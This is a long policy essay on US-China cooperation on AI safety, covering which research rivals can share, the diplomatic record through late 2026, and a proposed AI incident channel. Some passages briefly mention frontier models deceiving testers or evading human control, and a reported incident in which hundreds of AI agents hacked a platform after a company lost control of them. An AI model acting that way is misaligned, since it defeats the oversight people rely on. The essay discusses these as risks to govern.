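None of these changes proves that a particular barrier reduced collaboration. The pandemic stopped most travel in the same months as the visa ban, and papers appear long after the research begins. The Emerging Technology Observatory also found that joint AI papers at first increased slightly, from 2020 to 2021, while American and Chinese researchers wrote fewer papers together in other subjects.

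Counting lost papers may also understate the harm from barriers to collaboration. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of five million AI papers, found that joint work is more influential than work by either country alone. Some of that difference probably arises because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily and a joint paper has readers in two countries.

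The newest restrictions concern access to models, which matters more for safety research than for most other work because nobody can study how a frontier model deceives its testers without using the model. American researchers can download a Kimi or DeepSeek model and examine its internals, but Chinese researchers have no comparable access to Claude. If the strongest Chinese models also stop being open, each country's safety researchers will know about the other's most dangerous systems mainly from what the developers choose to publish.

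## Which safety work can rivals share without helping each other race?

Even with free access to each other's models, American and Chinese researchers would still have to decide which results to share, because much safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, makes models both better behaved and better at their tasks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that developers can use RLHF to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom and equality.

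Other safety research helps developers less directly. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they are useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are. If all safety work had such side effects, premise 5 would be much stronger, because the two countries could hardly cooperate without speeding each other up.

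### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues, who counted the joint safety papers, also worked out what a country risks by doing safety research with a rival:

- **It may advance AI everywhere.** A safety finding can make models more capable or easier to deploy. A country that wanted those gains for itself would lose by sharing them, and some gains may be too dangerous for anyone to pursue.
- **It may help the rival catch up.** The rival may benefit more than the leader does, either from the results or from the knowledge and equipment it gets to use along the way.
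- **It may reveal other secrets.** Researchers who want to know how much damage an AI could do to a country's computer networks need to know where those networks are weak.
- **It may give the rival a chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, or misuse shared computers.

The first two risks are easy to confuse. A discovery that helps both countries equally doesn't change the American lead, but it may let both build dangerous AI sooner.

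Bucknall and colleagues then judge how serious each risk is in four areas of research:

| Area | AI advances everywhere | Rival catches up | Other secrets leak | Rival does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
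| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Verification** research looks for ways to check a claim, such as how much compute a developer used in a training run. Confirming a claim about a model doesn't usually improve the model, and the partners can limit each check to facts that both already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protecting secrets is harder, because designing a check that runs on a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector who counts processors in a data centre will also see its security systems. A partner could also build a backdoor into a verification tool to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public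 and paying outsiders to find flaws.

**Protocols** are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework, a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues accuse Chinese actors of doing this in telecommunications, though they call such abuse the exception. A standard for protecting weights would have less to protect in China, where the leading companies publish the weights of most of their models.

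**Infrastructure** means the software and computers that safety researchers use. Sharing a program for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, probably reveals little. Sharing a computing cluster is riskier, because the chips that run a safety experiment can also train a dangerous model. The partners could monitor the cluster for this, which makes a secret breakthrough less likely. But the cluster would need advanced chips that the United States keeps from China, so Washington seems very unlikely to agree.

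Sharing **evaluations** can help a rival improve its models, even though a test doesn't itself change the model. A good test for a dangerous ability has to draw out the model's best performance, and the methods for doing that can also make the model better. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. A test can also show someone who wants a dangerous model whether they are making progress, and RAND warns that developers could train a model on a test of its hacking ability. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard, whereas tests for biased or false answers do not.

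Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann cite Bucknall and colleagues' paper but include some risk evaluations among their examples of work that benefits everyone.

The ratings are judgements and cover only risks. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that is new. The four areas leave out methods of training a model to behave safely, although a country that feared losing control of AI would presumably want its rival to have those most. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, because every country has an incentive to spread a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI do what people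 intend.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

Even when a topic is safe to discuss, talks can fail if each side means something different by it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which the researchers read in the original languages. They found the government documents through a database of digital regulation and Concordia AI's 2023 survey of Chinese AI safety. The Chinese set includes regulations, technical standards, two draft AI laws by legal scholars, and papers from Tencent, Alibaba and other companies. The American set includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, guidance from NIST, and reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on new models.

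Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They picked out 430 passages and labelled each with the risk or the method of governance it discussed. Two of them then rated how far the countries agreed on each subject:

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting experts, companies and the public |
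| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; opaque models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or compute; liability; pilot projects |

The moderate ratings conceal some large differences. American documents discuss how much a model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what they could find online. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested models for hazardous chemicals, but as a kind of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. An American evaluator and a Chinese one might both report that a model had passed a chemical weapons test and mean quite different things.

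American companies and Alibaba both support outside audits, but for different reasons. The American companies promised independent testing partly because they accepted that someone else should check their work, while Alibaba's paper recommends a neutral third party for companies that can't do the testing themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about AI that copies itself or evades control, but much more in the American ones.

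They recommend a different forum for each kind of topic. The two governments would discuss tests for national security risks and ways to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, companies would work on labels for AI-generated content, and unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute.

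The study describes the spring of 2024, and policy in both countries has changed since. President Trump rescinded the executive order that many of the American passages came from, and China's national framework now names loss of control as a risk. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that the areas where the two countries agree are not necessarily those where dialogue would do the most good. Any government would want to reduce the two risks with strong overlap, unreliable products and poorly informed users, but these risks are not why people fear a race.

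### When should a country want its rival to have a technique?

The hardest cases are techniques that make a model both safer and more capable. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, imagines one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and writes that this is probably "the kind of technique that we would want even our adversaries to adopt".

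A rough calculation shows when he is right. It uses the payoffs from the earlier game, in which winning the race is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, and assumes that only the first country to build superintelligence matters. Each country's AI starts with the same chance of causing a catastrophe, and the shared technique cuts that chance by a quarter for China's AI. If the 2 percent gain in capability is equivalent to 2 percent more compute, it is worth at most about six days by Scott Alexander's conversion.

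The United States gains from sharing if China wins anyway, because China's AI is then safer. It loses if those six days turn an American win into a Chinese one. Let *q* be the chance that China would have won without the technique, and *k* the amount by which sharing raises that chance. Sharing then pays if

- 0.10*q* > 1.80*k*, when the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent;
- 0.40*q* > 1.20*k*, when it is 20 percent.

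Suppose also that the finish is uncertain by about six months either way (one standard deviation). The table divides the benefit of sharing by its cost, so sharing pays wherever the result is above 1:

| American lead | Chance that China wins | Benefit ÷ cost, 5% risk | Benefit ÷ cost, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.1 | 12.7 |
| Six months | 16% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| One year | 2% | 0.7 | 4.1 |

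Sheehan's intuition holds in five of the six cases. A longer lead makes sharing less attractive here. Although a country far ahead can easily spare six days, it has little to gain from safer Chinese AI if China is almost certain to lose and only the winner's AI matters.

That last assumption is doubtful. Z.ai's model for building cyberattacks didn't have to be the world's best to be dangerous. If a Chinese AI could cause a catastrophe from second place, making it safer would benefit the United States no matter who won. With a one-year lead and a 5 percent risk, the benefit of sharing would then be more than 30 times the downside. A long lead therefore favors sharing safety work if a trailing rival's AI is dangerous and withholding it if not.

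The answer also depends on how much the technique improves a model's capabilities as a side effect. If it made a model 10 percent more capable, the loss from sharing it would be almost five times as large. Sharing would then no longer be worthwhile even in a level race, if the risk were 5 percent and only the winner's AI mattered. RAND argues that a lead of a few months could become more valuable if AI progress speeds up, which would increase the loss further.

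RAND also worries that better "seatbelts and brakes" might encourage Chinese organisations to take more risks, for example by putting AI that is safer but still unreliable into military systems. If China's AI were 25 percent safer in each use but China exposed it to a third more danger, the total risk would be unchanged.

In practice, nobody can measure safety or capability well enough to fill in these numbers before sharing a technique. Sheehan advises keeping the balance heavily in favour of safety and, where technical details seem too risky to share, discussing the general approach to testing instead. His best candidates for sharing are tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. But Bucknall and colleagues rate tests for biological dangers among the most sensitive things to share. Each country could reconcile these views by disclosing which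 dangers it tests for and what it does when a model fails, while keeping the test questions and the methods for drawing out dangerous abilities secret.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States gave its Cold War enemy, the Soviet Union, the basic designs of permissive action links (PALs), devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It had decided that it would be safer if the Soviets had better control of their nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding, argue that this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

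The United States thus explained how PALs worked without giving away the secrets of the bomb, but it did not share PALs with Pakistan or China. According to RAND, American officials feared a version of the seatbelt problem, that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. RAND thinks the circumstances in both cases tended to favour sharing, but American experts had not worked with their counterparts there, as they had with the Soviets.

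Nuclear weapon locks are a good precedent for the claim that rivals can share safety technology without trusting each other. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop a rogue officer from starting a war, so the United States did not need them to promise to use the locks. A Chinese developer likewise has its own reasons to keep control of an AI system.

The comparison works less well for the technology itself, because a better training method may well make a model more capable, whereas a better lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The closest equivalents in AI are measures outside the model, such as security for its weights or hardware that records how much compute a developer has used. Bucknall and colleagues mention another nuclear precedent that fits those measures better, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested verification methods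 together. The experiment helped them make progress on arms control.

### How much to put on the table

Proposals for exchanges with China differ mainly in how much technical detail they would let the two sides share. RAND's January 2025 commentary is among the most cautious. It suggests that the United States may do best to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management frameworks, incident reporting, when a model becomes too dangerous, and how to run a safety institute. Such talks could still help Chinese developers move faster, but they would generally protect the most sensitive technical details. RAND also wants American experts to get to know their Chinese counterparts now, because a lack of such contacts impeded cooperation on PALs.

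A later RAND study considers how to prepare for cooperation that may not be possible yet. Its premise, according to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), is that the United States benefits from keeping open the option of working with China, and it proposes five lines of effort for doing so. Someone who thinks Beijing is not interested today could still accept this premise, because a serious accident might change minds in both capitals faster than officials could draw up a plan.

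The Brookings proposal would let more across. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange their methods for assessing and reducing a short list of risks:

- cyberattacks;
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- failures, such as faulty code or mistaken advice, that could cripple critical infrastructure.

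Under MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, American and Chinese experts would compare how they test models before release and how they prevent dangerous behaviour, including alignment and methods of confining a model to a safe environment. Neither side would have to give anything up in return. Chip controls and Chinese access to the strongest American models would stay off the agenda. The US also wouldn't press China to stop publishing model weights, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. But the experts would discuss how to secure open-weight models, which neither country knows how to do.

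MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious plans for the talks because they think both need more trust than the two governments have. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo has suggested a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. But MacCarthy and Schonander hardly consider whether the exchange on alignment in their own plan would make Chinese models more capable, which is the side effect RAND most wants to avoid.

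Knight and Singer's Foreign Affairs essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), starts from dangers that cross borders, such as a person anywhere using AI to design a pathogen or attack a hospital's network. MacCarthy and Schonander took their agenda from the essay's two topics, which are a shared understanding of the risks and the best practices for reducing them. The shared understanding should come first because, as the chemical weapons tests show, the two countries could exchange best practices for years without noticing that they were trying to prevent different things.

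Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would decide which precautions to take for its own security, and would use talks with the other to improve those precautions and learn what the other was doing. He considers binding agreements a bonus. This approach makes cooperation easier to start, but it does little for a country that wants to take a precaution and fears falling behind if its rival doesn't. Sheehan admits that it may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

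### The case against sharing

A sceptic can raise three objections to all of these plans. Experts who discuss dangerous capabilities reveal some of what they know, sometimes just by the questions they ask. Official exchanges also make China's approach to AI look more respectable, although much of what its regulators call safety is control of political speech. And since American researchers lead in technical safety, most of the knowledge would pass from the United States to China.

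Leaks are a real danger, but an exchange adds to the risk only if it reveals more than researchers already publish. RAND finds some truth in the argument that China's skilled researchers will eventually make most of the same discoveries, but says that even a delay of months could be important. That is a reason to withhold particular techniques, not to avoid discussing how to report an accident. Chinese developers also have faster ways to learn from American companies, such as distillation, than a meeting of officials.

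The two governments can limit the problem of legitimacy by choosing their subjects carefully. They can discuss AI-assisted bioweapons without anyone endorsing Chinese censorship. Sheehan himself says the United States should not copy China's approach to regulation, parts of which conflict with American values on free speech. Standards are harder to separate from politics, because a shared standard for "safe" answers could include political rules. Siddiqui and colleagues would limit discussions in standards bodies to the safety of commercial products.

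America could also gain from sharing safety work, because it could learn from China's experience of regulating AI. All three of the AI regulations that China had in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still only discussing it. Sheehan adds that China has built a working system of registration, testing and labels for AI-generated content without dramatically slowing innovation. He also expects that some future safety advances may come from Chinese laboratories, which have been inventive with much less computing power.

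Refusing to share safety work would not stop China from developing advanced AI either. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that China will inevitably develop it, even if it stays behind the United States, and that Washington should therefore compete with China while cooperating on shared dangers. That is a reason to care about the safety of Chinese AI, but it doesn't settle how much technical help to give.

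The United States would also learn about China. Sheehan argues that without information about each other's precautions, leaders in both countries will assume that their rival is taking none. When a Chinese official claims in talks to take a danger "very seriously", American experts can ask how China tests for it, and the answers often show whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. Talks still can't prove that Chinese officials will keep a promise.

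This only works if both sides come to discuss safety. China could instead offer to do more about safety in exchange for looser chip controls. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if that happens, because a government that takes precautions only as a concession to a rival is unlikely to carry them out well.

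## What have the two governments agreed, and how much can such talks achieve?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. They had not agreed to slow, cap or pause the development of AI. Some of what officials describe as agreed is known only from one side's account:

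| Meeting | Both governments | One side's account | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | None | A scientific report, which the US later stopped backing |
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first round of talks | Complaints about the other side | One meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | Nothing that outsiders can check |
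| Beijing, May 2026 | AI talks in principle | US values will shape the rules (US) | Officials met in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents; more talks in November | Both will say "Super Intelligence" (US) | No public staffing or procedure by mid-November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | Humans must be involved in major military actions (US) | No explanation of how this would work |

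### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at Britain's first summit on AI safety, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories accepted that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", and listed problems with keeping models under human control among the dangers. They promised to study the risks together but set no limits. The next day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, backed a plan to work with AI companies to test new models before release.

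Two weeks later, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The delegations were also poorly matched, since the Americans sent technology officials while a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

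On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the firmest agreement on record, because both governments published the same commitment. It was also easy to make, because the United States had adopted the policy in 2022 and few leaders would want to give that decision away. The statement doesn't cover the steps before the decision, such as the warning system that reports incoming missiles or the software that recommends a response. A president who has only a few minutes to decide, and is given a recommendation presented as near certain, might have little real control over the decision.

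### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and accounts differ on how much he and Xi settled about AI. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) says they agreed to launch talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says they discussed the idea but did not formalise it. *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said in July it was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI. An agreement in principle, without a date or an agenda, would fit all three accounts. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

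Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, doubted that there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI, according to an interview reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then roll those out to the world. Bessent thought the American lead made talks possible, whereas Goldstein and Salib had argued that a close race makes a truce more attractive. If he meant that China would adopt American rules, Beijing has little reason to accept them.

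Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of the economy, met in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and described them as part of consultations on the economy and trade. Relations over AI were otherwise poor. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless.

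The leaders met at the White House on 24 September, and their public positions were far apart. Earlier that month, Trump had called fears about AI a hoax. Hours before the meeting, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". He added that his guardrail was the Department of Justice. Xi said that AI development must always be under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the talks, in which Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In the same account, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Each government thus attributed to the other's leader a view that he had not expressed in public that day.

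Two days later, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Its one-page statement gave few details.

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the talks aren't necessarily about AI far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the new name and "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of it, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. Neither phrase commits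 China to using the term. The two governments will need to agree much more clearly on what counts as an "incident" than they did on the name.

### Shenzhen

In a 10 November speech reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had proposed. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

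Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The main AI news came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

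Bessent described the military agreement in two ways in a single sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first version would cover every armed drone. Under the second, a country could let drones choose their own targets as long as a person had ordered the operation. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's recommendation is involved but exercises little judgement. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

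If China accepts the broader version, the agreement will go well beyond the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But armies may use AI in thousands of small decisions that outsiders cannot observe, unlike a missile launch, which is rare and visible to other countries.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. His position is consistent with the military agreement, because the agreement is about how armed forces use AI and he rejects international control over the technology itself. Bessent made the same distinction, saying that the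 military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

An advocate of racing could therefore accept everything the two governments have agreed so far, because the agreements cover incidents and weapons and don't require any developer to slow down. The official record is therefore limited evidence on premise 5, since it shows that the two countries can agree on some AI issues but not whether they could agree on a slowdown. The absence of global rules is no evidence that China would refuse them, because the American president opposes such rules.

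Xi's position has not required much of him either. As long as Trump rejects common rules, Xi can call for human control at every summit without having to accept inspections or delay a Chinese model. An American offer of a specific limit would test whether he means it.

The next chance for talks is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be the two leaders' fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, so they may not spend much time on AI.

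### What thirteen experts expect

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked two groups how much an official dialogue could achieve. He published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, before the Washington summit. The first group was seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people who take part in unofficial Track II dialogues or work on AI safety.

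Each person rated 12 possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance of meaningful progress, given all the ways American talks with China can fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American documents.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility:

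- **Nuclear risk**, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement.
- **Using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software.** Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help here, but the work itself would require close cooperation.

The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. He says the first three are technical subjects on which the two governments' interests generally align. The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London had chosen much the same priorities five months earlier. That isn't fully independent support, because Kimmel's sample included people who attend such dialogues.

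Thirteen people are too few to measure expert opinion. If the 50 percent line corresponds to the middle of the scale, a topic needs more than 21 points from the seven officials to cross it, so one official changing a 2 to a 4 could lift a topic over the line, from 20 points to 22. Even if Kimmel had picked the seven at random, each average would have a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points on a scale only four points wide, assuming the ratings typically varied by about a point. So the poll can't show that exactly two topics are feasible, or which of the leading topics is best.

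He also did not pick the respondents at random. All the officials came from his professional contacts, and the Track II group came from his contacts and their referrals, so people who share his outlook are probably overrepresented. The groups differ in more than negotiating experience. The Track II participants chose to join such talks, while former officials may remember the talks that collapsed better than those that quietly worked. The officials were all American, so the poll does not measure how Chinese negotiators rate the same topics.

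The gap between the groups is more informative than the ranking because it runs in the same direction on nearly all 12 topics. But one pessimistic official would lower the score of every topic, so the 12 results are not independent evidence. The poll is best read as a warning from a few people with relevant experience that experts who agree a problem is serious may be too optimistic about what governments can do together. It would be worth repeating with a larger sample that included Chinese officials.

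### How earlier agreements failed

The former officials had reasons for their pessimism. Kimmel describes three ways agreements between the two countries have broken down, and each could happen again with AI.

**An unrelated dispute can end the talks.** In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending military and law enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change, even though climate change was still a shared problem. It suspended the talks to express anger, and chose them because the United States valued them.

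AI talks face the same danger, and their connection to trade adds another. Bessent and He also lead the trade negotiations, and in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. Kimmel wants disputes over issues such as export controls to stay in economic channels, away from the safety talks. That is sensible but hard to do when the same two men are responsible for both.

**One side may not answer the phone in a crisis.** In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Beijing later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Lim and Kok note that American officials also could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes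 bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

The Belgrade case is the more worrying precedent. The Americans were calling in 1999 to explain an accident that had harmed China, which is the kind of call an AI incident channel is meant for. China's silence in 2023 is easy to understand, because answering would have meant explaining its balloon.

But military contacts have sometimes worked. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, saw intelligence suggesting that China feared an American attack. He telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. They spoke again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Nobody can prove that the calls prevented anything, but the two sides did talk when tensions were high.

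**A promise can depend on something nobody can check.** During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither country trusted the other to judge. It may have done some good at first. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but said the decline began in 2014, before the pledge.

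The two countries are now having the same argument about distillation. In September, the American agencies said the Chinese companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", and China denied the whole charge. A new promise not to "knowingly" support the copying of AI models would fail for the same reason as the old one. The Shenzhen agreement has a related weakness, because an outsider who sees a drone strike can't tell whether a person chose the target.

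### Does Beijing use talks to delay?

Some American policymakers think China has little reason to give anything up in direct talks. As Kimmel summarises their case, long negotiations preserve the status quo, which in some areas is "almost certainly China's objective". Talks also make Beijing look like a responsible power and can hold off binding rules. These critics point to China's slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking. They add that the two governments may use the same words for different things. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean AI that is safe for its users or AI that doesn't depend on foreign technology.

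Kimmel takes much of this seriously. He is sceptical of proposals for a treaty or a pause in training, because China may see them as a covert way to contain it and is reluctant to be as open as arms control requires. He thinks the closest parallel is China's nuclear policy, where it appears to be building towards parity instead of accepting limits while it is behind. If China treats AI the same way, it won't accept a cap that locks in the American lead, and the best time for a deal may come when the two countries are closer to equal.

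Drawn-out talks hurt the United States only if it holds back in the meantime, and so far it has not. Washington accused Chinese companies of distillation 12 days before the September talks and tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting in Shenzhen. American companies kept training models throughout. If Beijing was using the talks to delay, it didn't gain much. The objection would be far more serious if the United States paused development before negotiating, because China could then catch up during the talks.

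Talks could also do harm at home if a government used them as a reason to put off precautions it could take by itself. Kimmel notes that Washington, too, may want to talk without acting, since a dialogue gives leaders something to announce after a difficult summit.

Sceptics can still support some channels. Harding and Smith (2026), in *The Trump–Xi Summit*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, accept limited cooperation that serves American interests. They want summits to be "compliance checkpoints", at which the United States asks whether China has kept its earlier promises. The foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), published after the Beijing summit, predicts that future meetings will concentrate on managing tensions, testing commitments and limiting risks. An AI incident channel suits that approach because it gives away no technology and the United States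 will soon know whether China uses it.

A government that wants the channel to work can name the officials who will answer it, agree on a few examples of a serious incident and take part in a drill. These are easy ways to tell a real interest in safety from delay, since they don't require a government to trust its rival or reveal how its models work. If China were still debating the meaning of "incident" a year from now, the sceptics would have a good case, and the same test applies to the United States.

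### What a warning could do

A modest channel between the two governments could keep an AI accident from escalating. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American computers and might reasonably suspect American intelligence. A quick message from Washington that a company had lost control of its agents and was shutting them down could prevent China from retaliating.

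For the message to help, several things would have to go right:

1. The company notices what its agents are doing and tells its government quickly.
2. The government is willing to admit the failure to a rival.
3. Someone in Beijing with enough authority takes the call.
4. Beijing believes it.

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, whom Lim and Kok quote, sees the absence of private companies from the talks as an important gap. It affects the first step because the governments don't run the models and may learn of an incident only after the company has spent days working out what happened. Kimmel suggests that the two governments ask companies, scientists and safety organisations what the talks should cover. Washington had already invited public comments on its new Board of Trade with China.

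The fourth step may be the hardest. A government would also say "our AI did it" after a deliberate attack, so a warning would be more credible with evidence, such as records of the agents' activity or technical details that help the victim stop them. It would be more convincing still if it arrived before the victim noticed the attack. Governments may not want to share such details during a crisis, so they would do better to decide beforehand what a warning should contain.

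Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the channel doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He wants designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents, so that each side can establish the facts and the other's intentions early. Rivals can begin without trust, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their forces were doing.

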